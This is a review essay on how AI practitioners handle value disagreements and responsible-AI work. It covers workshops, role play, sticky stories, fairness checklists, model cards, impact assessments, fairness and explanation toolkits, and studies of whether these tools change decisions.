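Widder and colleagues' study contains little evidence on whistleblowing. One practitioner expected a project to break the rules and asked for all its requirements and documents. The practitioner planned to take them to the FBI but never did. Another thought that an objection to a company's whole business could only be taken to legislators and courts.

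Deng and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Ryan and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, that recommend giving practitioners accessible ways to report concerns externally when internal channels fail. It is unclear how non-profit organisations, journalists or other outsiders could support these practitioners. A whistleblower who has lost a salary or a visa needs more than a way to report concerns, and an outside body would need enough technical knowledge to tell a serious warning from an ordinary disagreement about a product.

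## Meetings and exercises that help teams discuss values

In spring 2022, some AI practitioners told Varanasi and Goyal about activities that had made meetings about value disagreements easier. These activities are the value levers introduced at the start.

### The levers practitioners described

| Lever | Who runs it | What participants do | What it produces | Difficulty it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
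| Outside certification | A consultancy | Choose values, assess impacts and test for bias | A common process and a list of values | Patchy central support |
| Scenarios and role play | Team members | Respond to a story or speak as someone else | Opinions from more of the team | A few volunteers do all the work |
| Panel | A data scientist | Hear what NGOs and government want from explainability | A better shared understanding | The same |
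| Field visits | An engineer | Meet user communities in India | New values to consider | The same |
| Prioritisation exercise | A user researcher | Argue from another role | A short list of values | Superficial discussion and conflicting values |
| Office hours | A central programme | Spend 30 minutes with an expert and a facilitator | Advice based on a concrete case | Disputes during development |
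| User stories | A user researcher | Watch or read about a user's experience | A change in priorities | The same |
| Open discussion | Team members or a central programme | Explain what they mean by a value | A sorted list of meanings | Colleagues talking past each other |

Varanasi and Goyal count ten but don't number them, so this grouping is approximate. Practitioners also circulated literature reviews, sorted user findings by value on an online board, gave updates on values at short team meetings and shared model cards, which are standard summaries of a model.

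The panel and the field visits let teams hear from people who would neither build nor sell the product. A data scientist at a start-up organised the panel to learn how different communities understood explainability. For example, a government agency might want explanations that an inspector can check, while an NGO might want ones that help someone appeal. The field visits were for a health-care model for parts of India with few resources. They helped colleagues who had rarely talked about values join the discussion, and helped others think about new values such as social justice. Varanasi and Goyal don't mention what the communities thought of the visits, or whether the model changed.

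Office hours were useful when colleagues had reached a deadlock. In one session, practitioners disagreed about how to make a product explainable and trustworthy. The facilitator asked them to imagine a woman who has had a miscarriage and keeps seeing content about babies. Even a good explanation of why she sees it could be very painful. A case like this lets a team discuss whether the product should explain the content, stop showing it or let her turn it off, rather than whether explanations are good in general. Teams can find such a case in half an hour, but they need more time to learn how many users it affects.

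In the open discussions, anyone who thought a value was important had to say what they meant by it. The engineer who described this gave "democratization" as an example. One person might mean that everyone can afford the product, and another that users get a vote on its rules. The engineer wanted a setting where people could fail, be corrected and learn, but that is hard to provide if the person correcting them also decides their pay.

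Certification also consists mostly of meetings. The policy director said the consultancy brought together a client's auditors, lawyers, managers and AI staff early, even if they could spare only a little time. The consultancy fitted any of this work the client was already doing into the process. The director thought this worked well in sectors with few technology staff, such as energy and mining, but the director's own organisation provided the service, so this is not an independent assessment.

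A certificate can't replace those conversations. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a start-up already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers an organisation's processes for governing AI, but not what each product has to do. They point out that certification doesn't automatically make a development team aware of the requirements for its own product.

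### Running the prioritisation exercise

The user researcher who ran the prioritisation exercise worked on a conversational language model. Varanasi and Goyal call the exercise adversarial because it asks people to bring disagreements into the open. They describe only its outline, so anyone who wants to run it has to fill in the rest. Here is one way to do it, with the example of a bank deciding whether its chatbot should remember earlier conversations:

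1. Choose one decision and gather the team early in the project. Varanasi and Goyal specify the early start but not the number of people. For a similar workshop at Google, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, recommend 8 to 16.
2. Give everyone someone else's role. Varanasi and Goyal mention the roles of both colleagues and users, but not who assigns them. The bank's engineer could argue as its lawyer, and the lawyer as a customer who shares a phone with relatives.
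3. Ask people to list as many values as they can that matter in that role. Whether they write or speak is not specified. Writing alone first is safer because nobody can copy the most senior person.
4. Compare the lists and mark the disagreements. In the researcher's team, diversity and inclusion caused the most. At the bank, the "customer" might want the chatbot to forget everything, while someone playing a customer with a poor memory wants it to remember.
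5. Discuss each disagreement, with reasons. Varanasi and Goyal don't say when people should stop playing their roles. It makes sense to do so before the team decides, so that nobody has to vote for a position they were only acting out.
6. Reduce the list to a few values. How to do this is not specified, although it is the hardest step. The team could vote, look for a consensus or leave the decision to the product manager, but it should agree on the method beforehand.
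7. Write down the decision, the strongest objection and who will do what. This step is not specified either. The bank might store conversations only if the customer agrees, and ask the engineer to test this on shared phones.

*Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes a 90-minute workshop on choosing between ideas for AI products. It is similar to Varanasi and Goyal's workshop, for which they give no timings. After a 20-minute introduction, participants spend 15 minutes individually rating three ideas and 10 minutes placing them together on a chart of risks and benefits. They then repeat both steps and finish with a 20-minute group interview.

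The facilitator also has to keep the discussion from ending too soon. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), which draws on pilot training sessions, recommends covering a wide range of issues and repeatedly asking participants which are the most serious and complex. As an example of an argument that could cut the discussion short, it describes someone claiming that a medical system must be acceptable if the patient trusts the doctor and the doctor says it is safe. In the pilots, the same task could turn out differently depending on participants' professions, so engineers may need a different facilitator's guide from nurses.

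Like other stand-ins, the lawyer can only guess what a customer would say, so the team should check the results with real customers. Varanasi and Goyal also recommend the exercise for conflicts with a client's business needs. This seems optimistic, because the client would at least have to take part, and nobody in the study describes a client doing so. The street-lighting team could have used the exercise to prepare a better case for safety, but the client could still have left the request in the backlog.

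### Influence and manipulation

Someone who ran or helped run one of the central programmes used another technique to start disagreements. They wrote controversial prompts that the team needed to hear, but put them in the voice of the team's own members so that they didn't seem to come from outside. This may well make teams less defensive. But if team members believe that a colleague really holds the view, the facilitator is deceiving them, and it would be better to say that the character is invented.

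The user researcher had thought about how this problem applies to user stories. To persuade colleagues, the researcher would highlight a clip of a user with a painful or poignant story. The researcher considered this an acceptable way of influencing the system if the story was representative, but said, "If that story is not representative, I'm manipulating the system."

This is a good rule, but it depends on whom the story is meant to represent. Suppose 200 people test the bank's chatbot and three give up because it can't understand their accent. A clip of one of them represents 1.5% of all testers, so showing it without that figure could mislead the team. But if only four testers had that accent, the clip also represents 75% of the testers who had it. The honest thing is to show the clip with both figures. If the researcher showed only typical users, the team would never hear about problems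 that affect small groups.

Rare cases can also matter because they are severe. The miscarriage example would be worth discussing even if it applied to one user in 10,000, provided that nobody presented it as common. A story is manipulative when it leaves a false impression, which an unusual story doesn't have to do. The researcher relied on regular self-checks to avoid being manipulative. A colleague with access to all the recordings would be a better check, since people are bad at noticing when they have picked the evidence that suits them.

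Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, had a language model write "sticky stories", meant to be severe and surprising, about harms that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, a system for planning repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps putting off its maintenance, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. A language model rated 99% of the stories severe and 78% surprising. It rated 89% relevant, compared with 98% of ordinary stories from a simple prompt.

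The lift story is invented, so it can't be representative of anything. It can still usefully prompt the team to ask whether the system neglects equipment that few people use, which they can check in their maintenance data. Using the story as evidence that such accidents are common would be manipulative.

### A controlled test of stories

Varanasi and Goyal report that practitioners had discovered the levers by chance and that very few teams had explicit practices for handling disagreement. They found little evidence of levers that engaged user communities directly. The evidence that the levers worked came from people who had used or organised them. Later workshop studies are also small, with an average of 12 participants across the 26 that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

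Nahar and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments after observing data scientists at a technology company in 2023. Many of those data scientists ignored responsible AI templates or filled them in only to satisfy clients. To recruit similar people, the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and filtered out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI, but five of the 29 participants turned out to be advocates for it.

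Each participant looked for possible harms in a project of their own, first without any stories and then with either ordinary or sticky ones, which the researchers assigned at random. The averages imply that 13 people got ordinary stories and 16 got sticky ones:

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
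| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

In total, the first group found about four new categories and the second about 22, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. One participant who worked on code generation had said its harms to society were very low, but after reading the stories accepted that the system might work less well on code written by people who don't use English.

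Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice may explain some of the improvement within each group. But it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, which did the tasks in the same order. The extra time is harder to interpret because, although both kinds of story were about the same length, participants could ask for more stories, and one participant spent 31 minutes on five. Some of the new categories may have come directly from the stories, and the researchers counted categories without testing whether the harms were likely.

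Two months later, nine people answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. The three from the other group had done less. This is encouraging, but people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply. Each participant also worked alone with a researcher, so the experiment can't show what happens when a team has to agree.

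### Before-and-after studies of groups

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) studied fifteen groups that took part in role play and discussions about ethics with AI agents. Before and afterwards, participants rated themselves on how well they noticed ethical issues and reasoned about consequences. Their scores rose by roughly 1.43 and 1.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). These gains are very large, but they come from comparing the same people before and after, and people who have just discussed ethics may rate themselves higher whatever the method. One participant said that simply having the chance to discuss ethics had made a difference, so it would be worth comparing the AI agents with an ordinary discussion of the same length.

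Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed a team for longer. In November 2025, eight employees of the start-up with the ISO certificate spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act. In three groups, they noted what they already did about each requirement and suggested what else to do. They then placed the suggestions on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each until they agreed. The study had no comparison group and too few participants for statistics, so the surveys before and after the session mainly provide comments. One participant had come to see the requirements as a basis for improving the product "instead of being annoyed by them". Seven of the eight still agreed that such work competed with product quality for time and money.

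The researchers tracked the workshop's results for eight weeks. In that time, the workshop led the team to set up a system for recording what its AI did. The developers already wanted such a system to find errors, so both the law and their own interests gave them reason to build it.

The chart shows a problem with letting a team set its own priorities. Participants rated measures that helped users or developers as high-impact, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as low-impact because they thought these mainly served auditors. But auditors are supposed to protect people outside the company, and none of the participants were auditors or outsiders. A different group might have filled in the chart quite differently. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer and led the session, so colleagues may have been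 polite about the exercise, although an outside researcher helped run it.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

The largest programme is at Google, where staff held more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. Each workshop takes one or two days. Beforehand, the facilitators talk to whoever requested it and write a story set in a future where the ethical problems of the team's technology have become obvious. Participants play users, affected communities, regulators or people who want to misuse the product. They then discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what the team is responsible for and what it doesn't know. Finally, they agree on "responsibility objectives", such as a design change or an investigation, to add to the project plan.

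Lange and colleagues studied the programme through workshop materials, facilitators' notes, interviews and observations of ten sessions. They had no comparison group and no formal measure of outcomes. The teams had volunteered, and all seven authors worked or had worked at Google. Lange, Keeling and colleagues made the case for the method in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), after more than 50 workshops, and said they were studying its effectiveness separately. The 2026 paper still describes its conclusions as hypotheses.

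It is more useful as a record of what goes wrong, and lists 24 ways a workshop can fail. Some senior engineers found role play silly, though one willing participant was usually enough to get the others to join in. One facilitator lost a team's confidence by making a mistake about its system, which a more technical colleague had to correct. In another session, a senior manager spoke first and defended decisions the team had already made, while junior staff kept quiet. The facilitators then asked for written answers before each discussion and called on junior staff by name. By the afternoon, the junior staff were questioning what the manager had said.

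According to the facilitators, a story tailored to the team's project mattered most during the workshop, and afterwards it mattered whether the objectives went into the project plan. Teams that added their objectives to the plan showed signs of returning to the issues later, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect later. This is plausible, but the keenest teams may also write the best objectives, and nobody systematically checked whether teams carried them out.

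Google's facilitators invite teams to ask whether they should pursue a project at all, unlike exercises that assume the product will go ahead. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* warns that participants may conclude from a risk of bias that nobody should build the system. That conclusion can be hasty, but Amsterdam's Participation Council had reasons for a similar one, and a facilitator should be able to distinguish a hasty objection from a reasoned one.

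### Discussions with people outside the company

Varanasi and Goyal suggest participatory design fiction as a way to include outsiders. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) explains that researchers might supply only the main characters and the beginning of a story about a future technology. Potential users and others then continue the story, criticise it and say which values the technology supports or hinders. The method could suit general-purpose AI, which people find hard to discuss in the abstract, because a story gives them a particular person and situation to talk about.

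*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three workshops that used similar methods, held in 2024 and 2025 with 8, 6 and 43 people. The first two were for members of the public, including priests, students and retired people. In one activity, they continued a story in which they wake up to find that something extraordinary or awful has happened with an AI agent. In the third workshop, government officials, AI and industry experts and NGOs worked in five groups with a design workbook. The aim was to learn what people valued and expected, so the workshops produced a set of design challenges and did not measure whether anyone's decisions changed.

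*Co-Producing AI* (2025) analyses transcripts of four three-hour workshops held in Montréal between January and May 2024. Nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five civil-society advocates took part, with five to nine people in each session. They discussed how to deal with ethical problems in AI and which methods had worked. The workshops brought practitioners and advocates together in the same room, which is still unusual. But they discussed AI in general, without a product, a budget or a launch date, so no company had to give anything up to reach an agreement.

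## Checklists, documentation and software tools

Many of the people affected by a workshop's decisions didn't attend it. An engineer may join the project a month later, and a client may want to know how the team tested the model. Companies use checklists, forms and software to keep a record for these people and to raise questions that a busy team might otherwise skip.

| Tool | What its user has to do | What other people can get from it |
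|---|---|---|
| Fairness checklist | Work through tasks at each stage of a project | A list of completed work that a manager can check |
| Model card | Answer standard questions about a model | A short description they can question without reading code |
| Guidebook | Look up advice while designing a product | A respected source to cite in an argument |
| Impact-assessment template | Write down whom a system could harm, and how | A record for compliance staff, clients and regulators |
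| Harm-spotting software | Build a prototype and consider the harms on screen | Attention to problems the team had overlooked |
| Fairness toolkit | Choose groups and measures, then run tests | Figures on how results differ between groups |
| Explanation tool | Run it on a model and interpret the charts | An estimate of which inputs the model relied on |

All of these tools leave the user to decide what to write down, which groups to compare and which charts to pass on. Companies also seem to use them little when they talk to outsiders. Only 7% of respondents in Kallina and colleagues' survey used a tool to help them involve stakeholders.

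### Adapting a fairness checklist

In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues published a fairness checklist they had designed with practitioners. It has six phases, from imagining a system to monitoring it after launch. A team using it starts by listing the people the system will affect, directly or indirectly, and what each group should gain. Later the team tests a prototype with a range of stakeholders, even if the system already meets the team's fairness criteria, because those criteria may have missed a harm. If the team can't fix a problem, it should write down why and consider giving up on the system.

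Pilots and surgeons can follow a checklist fairly exactly because they know most of the necessary steps in advance. This is harder for AI teams because a system's risks depend on where and how people use it. The checklist's designers therefore told teams to customise it, but not how. To study what customising involves, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants edited the checklist while thinking aloud and sketched how their team would use it. Only three had used this checklist before, and one had used another ethics checklist for data science, so much of the evidence is about what people expected to do. The paper doesn't say when the interviews took place.

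One data science manager on health projects usually scheduled a half-day meeting at the start of a project, with the checklist on the agenda. The team kept the checklist's basic structure and added concerns from its own field, such as American rules on patient data. Other participants expected the project or product manager to adapt the list and ask data scientists which parts applied. Far fewer mentioned external domain experts, though one engineer wanted to hear from clinicians, nurses and even billing staff.

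Some items were hard to turn into tasks. A policy adviser loved the question of who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone has to turn such a question into a task that a particular person can finish, such as interviewing ten tenants before the team chooses a prediction target. Participants said they often lacked the time or knowledge to do this.

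Going through the checklist together gave teams a shared vocabulary. Early on, the data science manager's team discussed when a model should include race or gender. When a colleague later asked why those columns were in the data, the manager could refer to that discussion and explain that the team needed them to measure the effect on each group. A cloud architect thought the awareness people gained from completing a few checklists mattered more than the documents. This is plausible, but a well-run meeting without a checklist might have the same effect.

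### Disputes over who owns it

Participants thought adapting the checklist was important, but it was often unclear whose job it was. The cloud architect called it a "gray zone" and said that without an owner the template might never improve. One participant wanted to add fairness questions to the existing privacy review because staff were tired of reviews. That would save time, but the company might then treat fairness as part of privacy, or two departments might argue over who was in charge.

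Participants also disagreed about who should judge the answers. One product manager wanted a trained adviser to read each completed checklist, point out what the team had missed and perhaps stop the project. The manager didn't know who had the authority to stop a project after a bad fairness test. The data science manager worried that people would treat a checklist from a compliance officer as "busywork", and preferred to give data scientists a way to force a conversation with the people in charge.

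These proposals are compatible if the team adapts the checklist and somebody outside the team who can delay a launch judges the result. Without that person, a team can complete every item and find a serious problem but have nobody to take it to.

The checklist doesn't settle conflicts of interest either. According to the cloud architect, clients' executives worried about responsible AI while their middle managers wanted the best performance figures. Many young data scientists wanted to top a leaderboard. The data science manager considered the checklist useful for people who discuss ethics in good faith, but had no way to get companies to do that.

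### Documents for people who don't read code

A model card can help colleagues outside engineering notice values the engineers have neglected. A senior engineer at a sustainability start-up told Varanasi and Goyal in spring 2022 that the company required a card for every model. Each card stated how the team had built the model, which population the data came from and which population the model would score. Having these facts in a standard format helped product owners think about "different values that are missing".

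Suppose the start-up's model predicts household energy use, and its data came from homeowners but it will also score tenants. A product manager can spot the mismatch by comparing two lines on the card, and can ask for a test on tenants without knowing the algorithm.

This only works if the card includes the right questions. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that adapted a documentation template to one dataset and then reused it for another that seemed similar. The reused version lacked sections that turned out to be very relevant to the new data, and nobody reading it could tell what was missing.

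These documents also benefit their readers more than their writers. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners, nine of whom used public templates such as model cards. A participant who led documentation work at a large company said colleagues gained very little from model cards and saw no reason to spend time writing down what they already knew. Engineers had to collect facts from several people, and at large companies some of those people had already left. The work often didn't count towards promotion.

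Clients influenced how much documentation consultants wrote. Some asked for thorough documentation, while others told consultants not to make it a priority. Some consultants were unsure whether they should tell a client what counts as ethical. One team regularly revised its documents in response to clients' comments, which probably made them clearer. But clients can only identify the information they need themselves. Participants found it especially hard to answer questions about possible misuse and later effects, the questions that matter most to affected communities.

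AI labels, modelled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances, are an even simpler form of documentation. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), 16 people compared sample labels with a model card, a research paper and other formats, and liked how easy the labels were to understand. However, only five rated themselves as beginners or ordinary users of AI, so the study has little evidence on the people who would need labels most.

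The labels showed the trade-off between a model's performance and the resources it uses, and seeing them made participants pay more attention to sustainability. Whoever designs the label also gains some control over which values a buyer considers, because a buyer comparing two energy grades may not think to ask about fairness. Participants disagreed about whether developers or a third party should certify the models.

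### Guidebooks, impact assessments and Farsight

Google's People + AI Guidebook advises designers and product teams on building AI products around people's needs. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yildirim and others in which practitioners said the guidebook showed them risks to customers that they had overlooked. Designers can also cite the guidebook when asking for resources. A manager can still refuse to pay for user testing, but the request is harder to dismiss as a Google recommendation than as a designer's personal opinion.

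An impact-assessment template requires more writing. Microsoft's version, which Nahar and colleagues copied for their experiment with stories, has several fairness goals, such as that a system should work equally well for different groups. For each goal, the user names the stakeholders affected, chooses the demographic groups to prioritise and explains what could happen to them. If a goal doesn't apply, the user writes "N/A". Users may discover a neglected group if they fill in the template carefully, but they can also rush through it in a few minutes.

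Bogucka and others (2024) designed an impact-assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists. According to Deng and colleagues, it won praise for matching the requirements of the EU's AI Act and fitting into developers' existing work. A document that serves both groups can prevent some arguments, such as when a compliance officer rejects a form because it describes the model but not the people the model affects.

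Farsight, which Wang and others (2024) designed with ten practitioners, is meant for an earlier stage, when people are building a prototype with a large language model and may not yet have thought about harm. As they work, the software shows them news reports about problems with related systems. Someone prototyping a tool to summarise medical notes might see a report about a summary that left out an allergy, and change the design before anyone depends on the tool.

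These warnings appear when changes are easy to make, but the user can ignore them. Nahar and colleagues suspect that such tools work best for people who already care about responsible AI, who are also more likely to volunteer for a test.

The papers that propose the template and Farsight are among 19 in Deng and colleagues' review that offer tools for a particular domain, application or stage of development (the number may be 18, because the review's citations for this figure list one paper twice). More than 100 of the 161 papers reviewed describe existing tools and guidance as too abstract. The new tools are mostly for particular stages of development, with fewer for particular fields, so a hospital and a newspaper may still have to work from the same general advice.

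### Choosing a fairness score after seeing the results

Software toolkits can calculate many fairness measures at once. Balayn and others (2023), cited by Deng and colleagues, found that many practitioners ran every measure a toolkit offered without understanding what the measures meant. They then used selected measures to argue that the model was fair.

As the hospital example showed, the same model can pass one fairness measure and fail another. A team that wants to launch can therefore report only the measures its model passes, without misstating any result.

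Running everything can also produce false alarms. Suppose a team makes 20 comparisons on a model that treats all groups equally, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real fairness measures overlap, so the exact figure would differ. But a team that has investigated several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

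It would be safer to agree on the main measure and the largest acceptable difference before running the software, and to write down the reasons. The team could still calculate the other measures if it reported all of them. A client or review board could then see whether the team had changed its mind after seeing the results.

### Deleting a column

Another mistake is to delete a sensitive attribute and assume that this removes the bias. In a 2022 study of fairness toolkits led by Wesley Deng, participants who considered sex sensitive tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring that attribute. This fails when other information in the data is related to sex.

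In an invented example, a bank trains a model to copy its loan officers' past decisions. Female and male applicants were equally likely to repay, but the officers approved 90% of the men and only 50% of the women. The officers ignored whether applicants had worked part-time, which more of the women than the men had done.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worked part-time | 600 | 100 |
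| Approved by loan officers | 500 | 900 |
| Approved by the model, without the column for sex | 400 | 900 |

The officers approved 390 of the 700 people who had worked part-time (56%) and 1,010 of the other 1,300 (78%). Part-time work made no difference to their decisions, but it looks like a disadvantage in the data because most part-timers were women. If the model approves everyone with a predicted chance above 60%, it turns down all the part-timers. The gap between men's and women's approval rates grows from 40 percentage points to 50, even though the model isn't given anyone's sex.

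Without the column, the bank would find the gap harder to discover, like a hospital that doesn't record its patients' groups. The data science manager who kept race and gender in the data to measure their effects avoided this problem. Lenders, however, often face legal limits on collecting or using such data, even for testing.

### Trusting an explanation chart

LIME and a similar explanation tool, SHAP, can show their results as charts. A chart looks precise, and people are good at inventing reasons for what they see. Kaur and others (2020) observed data scientists who trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

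Suppose a clinic's model predicts who will miss an appointment, and a chart shows that it relies heavily on patient numbers. The clinic's software might give people a new number after they miss an appointment, which a receptionist could probably explain in a minute. A data scientist who didn't know this might conclude that low numbers belong to loyal, long-term patients. The chart would correctly show what the model relied on, but the model would be using information that isn't available when the clinic needs a prediction.

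Practitioners can guard against this by writing down which inputs should matter before they look at the chart, then asking someone who knows the data about any surprises. This also gives domain experts a more useful role than looking at the finished chart.

Deng and colleagues found the same overtrust in several studies from 2023 to 2025. Practitioners use fairness and explanation software much more than they did before 2022, and some now adapt it to show what their stakeholders need to know. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people responsible for this work often lack the expertise or training it requires. Wider use without better training could mean that more people make these mistakes.

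Most fairness toolkits are designed for systems that sort cases into categories, which makes them harder to use with generative AI. A team testing a chatbot may need to judge its tone over a whole conversation, and standard toolkits largely lack a way to do this.

### Filling in the form

Nahar and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology company between April and November 2023, and saw documentation become a formality. The company had a governance team that wrote templates, trained staff and offered personal help. One data scientist still skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which helped with her current task. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

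A form can't influence the decisions it describes if people fill it in after making them. The writer also has little reason to think hard about it if the reader will only check for empty boxes. Writing "N/A" avoids the extra work or launch delay that an honest answer may create. One data scientist, asked by the researchers about possible concerns, immediately answered that the project had none.

The company's templates contained instructions and broke the work into steps, so poor guidance was probably not the main problem. The data scientists didn't see what the templates had to do with their projects, and client deadlines seemed more urgent. But the study covered one company, and the researchers couldn't observe everyday work or informal conversations, where people may have taken the issues more seriously.

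Some of Chang and Custis's participants worked for companies that required documentation before a launch or counted it as part of the finished project, which ensures that a document exists. Another participant's company did better by discussing documents in meetings with people from other departments, because writers took more care when they expected questions. A designer or lawyer could ask, for example, why the team thought fairness didn't apply.

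According to the 2026 review, box-ticking remains a worry, and documentation has other lasting problems. Teams within the same company follow different standards, nobody may be clearly responsible for the documents, and models change faster than people can update their documentation. An outdated model card can be worse than none if a client relies on it.

### Do the tools change decisions?

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) closely examined 27 tools, selected from a search in late 2022, along with 37 publications that discussed how well they worked. Most of the evaluations examined how easily people can use a tool (usability), and few examined whether using it causes the result its designers want (effectiveness).

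A tool can easily be usable without being effective. For example, an engineer might be able to complete a form for describing datasets without help, but just as many people might then use the dataset for something it isn't suitable for.

The evaluations were mostly small laboratory studies, often with one person at a time, so they left out the colleagues, managers and clients who might reject what that person found. Many also checked whether a tool fitted existing working habits, which makes people more likely to use it. But if those habits are part of the problem, a tool that fits them may change very little.

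Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety, so their findings don't show exactly how common each weakness is. All three worked for an industry research institution, and Madaio had helped design the fairness checklist. They had good reason to want favourable evidence about such tools, which makes their criticism more convincing.

Another review, by Kuehnert and others, found that about two-thirds of tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to do better with a method for outside experts to assess an AI system. The assessors interview people in each role and examine the data, code and documents. They then grade every stage of the project on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", grading how the team worked separately from what it produced.

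The researchers tried this on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a private company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. The method revealed problems specific to each system. Six outside experts also gave their opinions of the method. The company had already retired its tool, so the assessment came too late to change it, but the housing system was still being tested and could be changed. The researchers interviewed no one as a member of an affected community, although the method includes such interviews.

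Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is only early evidence. They say a proper test of effectiveness would assign the method at random and follow organisations over time to see whether their systems improved more than others. Nahar and colleagues used random assignment in their experiment with stories, but measured how many kinds of harm people noticed, not what happened to the products.

A rough calculation shows why full trials of checklists are rare. Suppose 20% of projects normally change their data or prediction target because of a fairness concern, and a good checklist would raise this to 40%. Researchers would need about 80 projects with the checklist and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have 160 comparable projects, and fewer would let researchers randomly assign teams to use the checklist.

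A company could learn something about a checklist's effects by introducing it in one department at a time and comparing the departments. It would need to count changed targets, new data and cancelled launches, because the number of completed checklists would only show that people had filled them in.
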